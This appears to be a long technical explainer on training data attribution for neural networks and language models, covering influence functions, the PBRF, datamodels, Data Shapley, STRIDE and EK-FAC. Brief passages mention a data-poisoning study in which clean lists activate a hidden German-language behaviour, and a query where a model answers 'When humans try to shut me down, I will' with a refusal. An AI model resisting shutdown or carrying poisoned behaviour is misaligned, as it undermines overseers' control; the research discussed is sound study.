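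For the squared error ½(y − t)², the divergence is ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the true target t. For the next-token loss, minimising the divergence amounts to training on the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. Using the divergence removes the non-convergence gap because, when ε is zero, θˢ is already the best solution, however early training stopped. Any change in the parameters therefore comes from removing the example.

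To get from here to an influence formula, write δ for the shift θ − θˢ and assume that it is small. The outputs on example i then change by about Jᵢδ, where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Near its minimum, the divergence is about ½(Jᵢδ)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢδ), where Cᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Averaging over the training examples gives ½δᵀGδ, with

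$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\top} C_i J_i$$

This is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. G omits the part of the full Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs, which can be negative. Because each Cᵢ has no negative curvature, G has none either.

The removal term is approximately a constant minus ε∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀδ. The problem is now to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta - \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

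Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

This is the earlier influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian in place of H. Multiplying the shift by the query gradient gives the influence score. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this formula to choose how to weight data when steering a language model through its internal activations, and calls it the exact influence for the PBRF. The formula gives the exact rate of change, but using that rate to estimate the effect of a whole example still introduces linearization error.

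In the four-number model that stopped at 5, the PBRF without damping predicts 3.33 after the 10 is removed, a shift of −1.67. The influence formula gives −1.25, and a warm start that continues to the minimum gives −3. Most of the difference between −1.25 and −3 therefore arises because the formula approximates the PBRF rather than the result of the warm start.

### How well the estimates match the PBRF

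Bae and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, regression networks for concrete strength and building energy, an image-reconstruction network, several image classifiers and a two-layer language model. For each model, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and trained towards every objective in the sequence. To exclude as much randomness as possible from the comparison, the cold start reused the original initial parameters and, for the original length of training, the same batch order.

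The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The last column gives rank correlations, and the others give Pearson correlations.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
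| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The correlations are much higher with the PBRF than with retraining in every row. The exact values for retraining are less reliable. If each correlation rests on 20 removals, anything between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, and an appendix to the same paper gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.93 but the rank correlation is only 0.52, so the estimates are much less reliable for ordering its training examples than 0.93 would imply.

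Bae and colleagues split the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, whose sizes explain why the two disagree in neural networks. They measured each part as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while the linearization and solver errors were 0.001 and 0.002. For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places.

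The language model was trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Its three gaps were 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, its linearization error was 5.0 and its solver error was 3.3. The gaps still account for most of the disagreement, but the two errors make up a larger share than in the image classifiers. Bae and colleagues report correlations only for image classifiers and regression networks, so their evidence for language models is more limited.

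A second experiment isolates the effect of unfinished training. It uses two warm starts, one with the full data and one without the example, and subtracts the first result from the second. In the model that stopped at 5, these would end at 4 and 2, and the difference of −2 excludes the effect of unfinished training. For a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.21 with a single warm start, 0.73 with the difference between two, and 0.98 with the PBRF.

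Bae and colleagues also re-examined the causes that Basu and colleagues had proposed. More weight decay reduced all five parts of the disagreement, which fits the earlier results. Greater depth had no strong effect. Wider networks had less linearization error, although Basu and colleagues had found that agreement with retraining worsened as width grew. Both findings can be true because linearization error is a small part of the total disagreement.

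The two studies disagree more directly about how much the starting point of retraining matters. Basu and colleagues found little difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters, but Bae and colleagues found that this difference, the warm-start gap, was among the largest gaps they measured. They suggest that studies like Basu and colleagues' missed part of the problem by using strong regularisation or training to convergence, which shrink the gaps but aren't typical of how people train neural networks.

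### Whether the PBRF is the right question

The high correlations partly follow from how the PBRF was defined. Bae and colleagues constructed it so that its first-order solution would be the influence formula, which leaves only linearization and solver errors to cause disagreement. The experiments show that these errors are small when one example is removed, so someone who designs a faster solver can now check it against a definite target.

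Users may not want to know the PBRF. In the earlier model, where only one training example taught b, the PBRF leaves b at 1, so the example has no effect by this measure, although the model would never have learned the value of b without it. Similarly, a document could score close to zero even if it was the only one from which a language model memorised a rare fact. A publisher who asks whether the model would know that fact if the publisher's document had never been in the training data is asking about a cold start.

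The PBRF may be more useful than retraining for debugging a model already in use, since it describes a small change to that model. It can also identify faulty training examples without matching the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of their MNIST training images random labels, then ranked the images by the PBRF's estimate of each one's effect on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images.

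*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson that researchers should state the quantity they want separately from the method they use to estimate it. A low correlation with retraining may mean that a method is inaccurate or that it accurately estimates a different quantity.

### Two training runs on the same data

The leave-one-out effect may be hard to measure because a single retraining mixes the effect of removing the example with chance differences between training runs.

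Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of removing a training example cannot be distinguished from chance. They used training sets of only 150 MNIST digits from three classes and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs so that they could remove every example in turn. For each removal, they trained ten networks with the example and ten without it, and kept the last five saved versions of each. They then tested whether the average change in loss was distinguishable from zero for every pair of training and test images, which came to 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs.

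The reported p-values give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the removal had no real effect. Pure noise would give an average of about 0.5. For the digits, a small convolutional network had an average p-value of 0.331 when the initial parameters varied and 0.025 when only the order of the data varied. For the photographs, the averages were 0.692 and 0.487, so most removals had no detectable effect even after ten runs with the removed data and ten without it.

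Some pairs showed a consistent effect in every experiment, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. The advice is sound but hard to follow for a large model, because identifying these pairs requires the repeated training that attribution methods are meant to avoid.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compares leave-one-out scores from pairs of runs that differ in initialisation, data order or batch size. The average correlation between the two runs' scores was below 0.15. If two measurements of the same effect agree so little, no estimate can agree well with both. A low correlation with the scores from one retraining is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method.

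Averaging over training runs reduces the effect of random variation between them, but it takes many runs. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of trained models needed for one example grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a document changes the average loss by 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the estimated change to half the effect would take 800 runs with the document and 800 without it.

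Fixing the random seed gives both runs the same initial parameters and data order, but removing one example can still shift every later example to a different place in the sequence of batches. Small early differences can also grow until the two runs end in different regions of the parameter space. Bae and colleagues reused the initial parameters and batch order in their cold starts, and the correlations were still poor.

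However, a fixed training run is predictable in principle. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC, a method that differentiates through every step of training and predicts the effects of changing the data almost perfectly. MAGIC needs a separate calculation through the whole run for every query.

### Attribution for a distribution of models

If the same data can produce many models, one can measure how removing an example changes the average loss across them. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls this change the expected leave-one-out score and argues that influence functions approximate it poorly. The paper derives the influence formula only by assuming that the parameters and the Hessian stay constant throughout training, which they usually don't.

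*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as drawing one model at random from a distribution that the data determine. An example's influence on any chosen output is then the change in that output's whole distribution when the example is removed from the training data.

One way to measure that difference is to compare the means, which gives the expected leave-one-out score, up to sign. Others are to compare the variances or to use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Suppose a model trained with a certain document gives an answer a probability of 0.5 in every run. Without the document, it gives 0.2 in half the runs and 0.8 in the others. The mean is still 0.5, so comparing the means would show no effect. But the variance rises from 0 to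 0.09, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.3.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate such a change without retraining. They train several models on the full data, calculate how removing the example would shift each model's parameters, and apply the shift. They treat the shifted models as a sample from the distribution of models trained without the example. To test this on a network that predicts the strength of concrete, they removed a fixed subset of the data and compared the shifted models with models retrained without that subset. The distribution of the shifted models was closer to that of the retrained models than the distribution of the full-data models was, both in its mean and in Wasserstein distance.

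The shift can come from unrolling, which differentiates through the training steps, or from an influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two agree after long enough training, under certain conditions and apart from one component. The reason is easiest to see with a single parameter. Let r be the sensitivity of the parameter to the weight of an example, h the curvature, g the example's gradient and η the size of a training step. Near a minimum, each step shrinks the existing sensitivity by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds a push proportional to ηg. Ignoring constants, the sensitivity stops changing when

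$$r = (1-\eta h)\,r + \eta g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{g}{h}$$

The influence formula estimates the shift in a model's parameters as the gradient divided by the curvature. The argument for it still holds when the loss has several minima and each training run settles into a different one. Influence functions then describe how each of the resulting models would shift, even though a retrained model may not end up near the model it is compared with. Their estimates may therefore have matched leave-one-out retraining poorly partly because the tests averaged over too few runs.

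The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and it requires training to approach a minimum quickly enough and settle there. If training approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, the sensitivity can be expected to grow without limit. The example's gradient must also have no component along directions in which the training loss is flat, and the remaining curvatures can't be arbitrarily close to zero. These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but language model pretraining usually stops while the loss is still falling, before it settles at a minimum.

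The influence function omits the component along the flat directions of the loss. This component depends on the training path and may never converge. It is zero for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to decide which training data to discard for a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model. Influence functions did better there as a distributional method than with a fixed seed. The researchers also used distributional influence to find influential examples for diffusion models, which generate images. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies a related distributional method to large language models.

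Unrolling and influence functions both rely on the rate of change for a small reduction in an example's weight, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the example completely. In the two-parameter model, reducing the second example's weight to a half or even a hundredth of its original value would slow b's approach to 1, but b would still get there. b stays at 0 only when the weight is zero, and no derivative taken at full weight after long training shows this.

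## Removing many examples at once

Suppose a model can learn a fact from either of two identical documents, and learning the fact lowers its loss on a query by 1. Removing one document doesn't change the loss, because the model still learns the fact from the other, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing both raises the loss by 1. Anyone who ranked the training data by exact leave-one-out effects would conclude that neither document mattered.

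### Effects that don't add up

This can also happen with examples that aren't identical. In the four-number model, which predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 1 raises the loss on the test value 2 by 2.5, and removing the 2 raises it by 1.56. These effects sum to 4.06, but removing both values raises the loss by 8.13, because the mean of the remaining 3 and 10 is 6.5. The influence scores of the two values sum to only 2.5.

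The sum of individual effects can also be too large. If a model needs two documents together to learn something, removing either one has an effect of 1, so the sum is 2, but removing both also has an effect of only 1. Clean data can also make poisoned data work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists that a German-speaking copy of the model had written for a user called Michael. The model answered Michael in German only after they added clean lists for other users.

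Deng and colleagues note that methods for scoring groups often assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' individual effects. This assumption is convenient because the most influential group of 100 examples is then the 100 with the largest individual effects. Without it, each of the 2ⁿ possible groups of n training examples needs its own calculation.

The assumption works better for some groups than for others. In logistic regression, rescaling each estimate by the example's leverage, as Rubinstein and Hopkins do, gave accurate sums for both random groups and clusters of similar examples. They also prove a bound on the difference between the rescaled sum and a full Newton step for the group. The bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed and with how much the examples overlap.

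Duplicate examples overlap completely. If a linear regression has two identical points, each with a leverage of 0.45, removing both shifts the parameters by 10 times the sum of the plain influence estimates, because together the points supply 90% of the curvature in their direction. Rescaling each estimate for its own point's leverage gives a sum only 1.8 times the plain one. Sums of single removals are therefore unreliable for a web corpus with many copies of the same page.

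### Datamodels

A more direct approach is to measure groups from the start. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on a query. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output on a subset S′ from the examples it contains:

$$\hat f(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i\in S'} w_i$$

The weight wᵢ is the score of example i. The output is the model's margin for the correct class over the highest-scoring other class, so a positive weight means that the example helped. The regression fits one weight per training example, or 50,000 for the photographs of CIFAR-10. To avoid fitting noise, it uses the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. An unpenalised fit to 300,000 models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000.

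For the two identical documents, suppose each subset contains each document with probability ½. Models trained with the first document always learn the fact, and models trained without it learn the fact half the time, so the first document gets a weight of ½. So does the second. The formula correctly predicts a drop of 1 from removing both, but wrongly predicts a drop of ½ from removing one. If the subsets keep 75% of the data, the weights fall to ¼ and the predicted drop from removing both is only ½. The weights therefore depend on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues fitted separate datamodels for several subset sizes and found that each datamodel predicted some removals better than others.

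On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 models trained on the same half. A harder test removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, choosing those with either the highest influence scores for the query or the largest positive or negative datamodel weights. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a satellite image dataset.

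Datamodels also found small groups of training images on which a prediction depended. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing an estimated 250 or fewer training images would make the model misclassify the test image. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 would be enough, whereas the best of several alternative methods, which included influence functions, needed more than 600 to do the same. Ilyas and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining, and in over 90% of cases removing the group did cause the error.

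The drawback is the number of training runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, and more on subsets of other sizes. At 17 seconds per model, the 300,000 runs alone would take a single GPU about two months. The same models can be used for every query, but even a few hundred pretraining runs are impractical for a large language model.

### Memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a pool of models in a simpler way. For each training example, they compare how often models trained with and without it classify a query correctly. If the query is the training example itself, the difference measures memorisation, which is self-influence computed with accuracy instead of loss.

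Each model trains on a random 70% of the data, so every model can be used in every example's estimate, either as a model trained with that example or as one trained without it. Estimating the leave-one-out effect of each of 50,000 examples to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 5 million training runs, while estimating the subset version takes on the order of 100. For better precision, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

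The subset version measures something slightly different. Each of our two identical documents would score 0.3, since 70% of the models that lack one copy have the other.

Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. When they selected the CIFAR-100 pairs twice, using 2,000 models each time, about 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other. The two selections were much more consistent than leave-one-out scores from single pairs of runs.

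They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs at once and trained 100 new models. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, 2.4 of which came from the test images in the pairs. The scores had correctly identified which predictions would get worse when the group was removed.

Most of these test images depended on a single training image, including 1,298 of the 1,462 in the ImageNet pairs. Many training images therefore have influence that redundancy doesn't hide. Very high scores, above 0.4, almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

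Retraining only the last layer of the network was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. Most of the memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on all the data and were not retrained.

### Data Shapley

In *Data Shapley* (2019), Ghorbani and Zou treat the problem as one of fair payment and argue that leave-one-out effects value data unfairly. In our example, each of the two identical documents would get a value of 0, although together they are worth 1.

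Their alternative comes from game theory. Add the training examples one at a time in a random order, credit each with the improvement it brings when it arrives, and average over all orders. Whichever of the two documents arrives first earns 1 and the other earns 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If U(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S, the value of an example z is

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\not\ni z\\ |S|=k}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big]$$

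The inner sum runs over all subsets of size k that exclude z, and every size gets equal weight. Feldman and Zhang relate their estimate to the Shapley value for subsets that keep half the data. Their estimate is closer to the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight, because nearly all subsets of a large training set contain about half of it.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. An example that never changes performance gets zero, examples with equal effects get equal values, the values sum to the total performance, and the values for several queries can be added. These are good conditions for dividing a payment, but they don't ensure that the values predict the effect of removing examples. If ten identical documents each teach the fact, each has a value of 0.1. Removing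 nine of them doesn't change performance, although their values sum to 0.9.

An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), the usual approximation goes through the examples in random orders and stops each pass once further examples barely change performance, counting the contributions of the rest as zero. Each step still requires training a new model. Wang and colleagues add that the randomness of training makes the values very unstable.

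Their own method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit for each training step among the examples in that step's batch. It considers how the loss on the query would have changed if the step had used only some of the batch, applies the Shapley formula to these changes and sums the results over the whole run. For small steps, the credit at step t is approximately

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

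where ηₜ is the step size. In this approximation, the effects of the examples in a batch add up, so averaging over subsets is unnecessary. A more precise version subtracts a term that depends on the curvature of the query loss and on the other gradients in the batch. An example then gets less credit if the others push the model in the same direction.

The calculation is fast because it avoids forming each example's gradient. In a linear layer, that gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient at its output, b. The dot product of two such gradients is (a·a′)(b·b′), and ordinary training already computes all four vectors. On a small GPT-2 model, the simpler version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and the more precise one ran about half as fast.

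Wang and colleagues also removed a large group of texts. They computed values for about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of pretraining text, using the Pile's validation set as the query. About 16% of the texts had negative values under the more precise version. A model retrained without these texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps.

Redundancy is still a problem for In-Run Data Shapley. The correction for similar examples works only within a batch, and two copies of a document will usually be in different batches. If the model learns a fact from the first copy, the second has a small gradient and gets little credit. Each step also starts from parameters that all the earlier data helped to produce, so the method doesn't simulate a run without the group. The queries must be known before training starts, and the fast calculation is exact only for plain stochastic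 gradient descent, not for Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers now often judge attribution methods by how well their scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures this for one query as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it.
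2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gives to the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the losses, with the sign reversed so that it is positive when subsets with higher sums have lower losses.

The reported LDS is usually an average over many queries. The four-number model has six subsets of two values, and for the test value 2 they give:

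| Subset | Sum of influence scores | Loss on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 1, 3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 1, 10 | −1.5 | 6.13 |
| 2, 10 | −2.0 | 8 |
| 3, 10 | −2.5 | 10.13 |

The influence scores have an LDS of 0.90. The exact leave-one-out effects put the subsets in the same order, so their LDS is also 0.90. A perfect LDS requires scores whose sums put the subsets in the correct order, and even the sums of exact leave-one-out effects may not.

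The LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores the size of the effects, and the impossible influence score of −3 for the 10 does not lower it. The LDS also rarely tests the removal of every copy of a widely repeated document. If a corpus contains 20 copies, a random half of it will lack all of them about once in a million draws. And because each sum covers a large part of the training set, a method can misjudge the one document that matters most for a query and still score well. However, if each subset gets only one training run, random differences between runs lower the LDS of even a perfect method.

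### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear formula of datamodels but computes the scores without training a model for each subset. It starts from one trained model and learns a small correction for each subset, which uses the model's internal activations to adjust its next-token predictions. Each correction has to improve predictions on the texts in its subset and leave other predictions unchanged. Another term in the training objective encourages the effects of the corrections to be additive.

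For a new query, they apply each correction in turn and measure how much the loss falls, which gives one measurement per subset. They then use lasso regression to look for a small number of training examples that explain all the measurements. Their largest setting has 11.4 million training examples and 1,000 subsets. If only 50 examples matter and their effects add exactly, the number of measurements needed is on the order of 50 × ln(11.4 million / 50), or about 617.

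The corrections learn from the text of a subset, not from models retrained with or without it, so only experiments can show whether they reproduce the effects of retraining. Dagli and colleagues tested this on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets that each kept 30% of the pretraining data. STRIDE's average LDS ranged from 0.158 to 0.179. AirRep, which learns text representations for attribution, scored from 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models. LoGRA, which uses influence functions with compressed gradients, scored from 0.113 to 0.127, and TF-IDF, which only compares words, scored from 0.084 to 0.095. STRIDE took 9.9 hours to score 500 queries on the largest model, while AirRep would have taken an estimated 116 hours.

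These scores are low in absolute terms. With 256 subsets, a single query can reach a correlation of about 0.12 by chance. On the largest model, STRIDE's scores averaged 0.167 with a standard deviation of 0.131, so for some queries the method probably did no better than guessing. The averages show that it captures some real influence, but they don't justify much trust in any one top-ranked document. For example, when a model continued "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal, the document STRIDE ranked highest was advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown.

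STRIDE beat AirRep on two of four fine-tuning datasets, with an LDS of 0.243 against 0.226 on the instruction dataset Alpaca. AirRep did better on the other two. The largest gap was 0.461 against 0.400 on a safety dataset, but that comparison used only five subsets. On Alpaca, STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to about a third of the training examples, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that only a few matter.

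### Attribution decay

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT reported in *Nature Communications* that removing any one piece of training data changes an image generator's outputs less as the training set grows, an effect they call attribution decay. To measure it without repeated retraining, they built generators from many small models, each trained on a different slice of the data. They can remove an image's influence exactly by switching off every model trained on it. According to the press release, WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, these ensembles produced images about as good as those of 24 conventional generators trained on the same data.

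For each generated image, Dai and Gifford made every version that would result from removing one piece of training data, and measured the distance between the original and the version that differed most. They used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The distance shrank as an inverse power of training set size, whether they compared pixels or meaning.

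The decay also appeared in 1,282 models trained separately at small scale, which suggests that it was not just a side effect of using ensembles. It persisted even when the removed images were a constant fraction of the data, so it doesn't seem to arise only because one image is a smaller share of a larger training set. This suggests that in a large collection the remaining images can provide much of what a model would have learned from a removed group.

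Each removal can cover more than a single image. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, describes a generator trained on public-domain works by 744 artists. Dai and Gifford recreated one of its outputs 744 times, leaving out a different artist each time. But removing an artist's works doesn't necessarily remove the artist's influence. Yavuz asked Dai whether a generator could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* with none of Hockney's work in its data. Dai replied that this was speculative, but that it could if traces of the painting remained, for instance in parodies.

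Dai argues that if removing any single piece of data leaves an output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. That follows if attribution means the leave-one-out effect, but the data as a whole may still have contributed, and the contributors may still deserve payment. Removing either one of our two identical documents also has no effect, although the model learned the fact only from them. In Dai's case, the Shapley value would divide the credit into many small shares instead of setting it to zero.

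The experiments covered only image generators, including some that work from text prompts. Much of what language models learn, such as grammar and widely reported facts, is also highly redundant, so attribution decay seems likely there too. But the answer to a question about an obscure person may depend on a single page, however large the corpus is. Feldman and Zhang found many test images in ImageNet that depended on one training image, even though the training set has 1.2 million. For text, the result also depends on which output is measured. Removing a document might make the most likely answer less probable without changing its wording, and the leave-one-out effect on the loss would reflect that change even though the answers would be identical.

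## Computing influence in models with billions of parameters

Applying the influence formula to a large language model involves two large computations. The first is inverting a curvature matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. LiSSA avoids this inversion but takes thousands of steps per query. The second is computing a gradient for every candidate document, which Grosse and colleagues estimated in 2023 would cost millions of dollars per query for a whole pretraining corpus.

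### Two small matrices per layer

The influence formula for the PBRF uses a curvature matrix called the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. For a language model, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the average outer product of the gradient with itself, provided we sample the target tokens from the model's own predictions instead of taking them from the training text. We can therefore estimate the curvature from gradients alone.

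K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse designed in 2015 to speed up training, makes the curvature estimate small enough to invert. It treats the layers as independent, keeping only the blocks of the matrix that relate weights within the same layer, so each block can be inverted separately.

A single block is still much too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its block has about 4.5 quadrillion entries. To shrink it further, K-FAC uses the same fact as In-Run Data Shapley: a layer's gradient is an outer product gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages:

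$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\top}\big] = A\otimes S$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. A is 4,096 × 4,096 and S is 16,384 × 16,384, so together they have about 285 million entries. The full block has roughly 16 million times as many.

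The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so we don't need to build the large matrix. We arrange the query's gradient for the layer as a matrix V with 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, and compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Inverting the two factors takes on the order of 4.5 trillion operations, compared with 3 × 10²³ for the full block.

Damping complicates this, because A ⊗ S plus λ times the identity is no longer a Kronecker product. We can still invert it using eigenvectors. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue. So we can rotate V into the eigenvector basis, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotate the result back.

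EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the eigenvalues. Each new eigenvalue is the mean square of the actual gradients' components along the corresponding eigenvector. There are only 67 million eigenvalues, one for each weight, so we can store them separately.

Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input and output gradient are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the other half. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is 4 on half the examples and its mean square is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the mean square of the input by the mean square of the output gradient. Both are 2, so it gets 4. Without damping, this underestimate would double the estimated shift. EK-FAC measures the mean square of the weight's gradient directly and gets 8. In a real layer, EK-FAC corrects the scale along each direction, but the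 directions can still be wrong.

The correction is especially useful for text, because a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The sum of 512 tokens' contributions along some direction has 512 times the mean square of a single contribution if they are independent and average zero, but 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar might be closer to the independent case and directions related to a passage's topic closer to the identical one, so no single scaling factor would suit both. They estimate A and S as if the tokens were independent, then refit the eigenvalues using gradients summed over whole sequences.

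EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For the example layer, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues total about 352 million numbers, more than five times the number of weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues also split the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks.

### Tests on models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use influence functions at this scale, applying EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They included only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token's representation separately. These weights make up most of the parameters, and earlier research had traced factual knowledge to them, but the scores miss any influence through the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

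They checked the scores against the PBRF instead of against retraining. They trained small regression networks and image classifiers on the PBRF's objective until convergence, and measured how well the results correlated with the influence estimates over 500 random training examples. For the 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated the PBRF with many training steps, using five queries that included the shutdown reply. In all these tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both were more accurate than the dot product of the two gradients. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries, because LiSSA repeats its whole calculation for each one.

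In the language model, the sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those with the largest gradient dot products had no noticeable relationship to it. This supports including the curvature, although shared words are weak evidence of influence.

The tests show that EK-FAC is a good substitute for a slow solver, but not how well either method would predict the result of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, because the PBRF describes only small changes to the finished model. The language-model test also used the smallest of the four models, and all four were smaller than the assistant that wrote many of the replies the researchers studied.

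### Fewer training gradients

EK-FAC makes the inverse fast to apply, so most of the computation goes into the training gradients. A training gradient is the same for every query, so it can be reused across many queries. In this method, which Grosse and colleagues call query batching, they first apply the inverse to all the query gradients and hold the results in memory. Then they go through the training sequences, compute each gradient once, take its dot product with every stored result and discard the gradient.

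The queries are hard to fit in memory because each one is as large as the weights. But a gradient matrix is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens. This bound no longer holds after multiplying by the inverse curvature, but a rank-32 approximation still gave almost the same influence scores. For the example layer, the approximation replaces 67 million numbers with about 655,000, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

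The other option is to compute fewer gradients. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues first ranked the corpus with a version of BM25 and computed influence only for the top 10,000 sequences. This saves much computation but excludes any influential text that shares few words with the query. If two queries have different influential sequences, the BM25 ranking could have caused the difference.

They used the filtered results to decide how much unfiltered text to search. For each query, they took the ten highest scores among the filtered sequences and estimated how many random sequences they would have to search to find ten that scored at least as high. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million. For the rest of their experiments, they searched at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. This is a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed sequences with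 even more influence than the ones they found.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, an influence score is a sum of one contribution per layer. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the score can be split further to show which part of a passage mattered. But a token's contribution depends on the tokens before and after it, so deleting the token with the highest score may not have the largest effect. Each score is also assigned to the token just before the one being predicted, so if "President George Washington" matters because it taught the model to predict "George", the highlighted word is "President".

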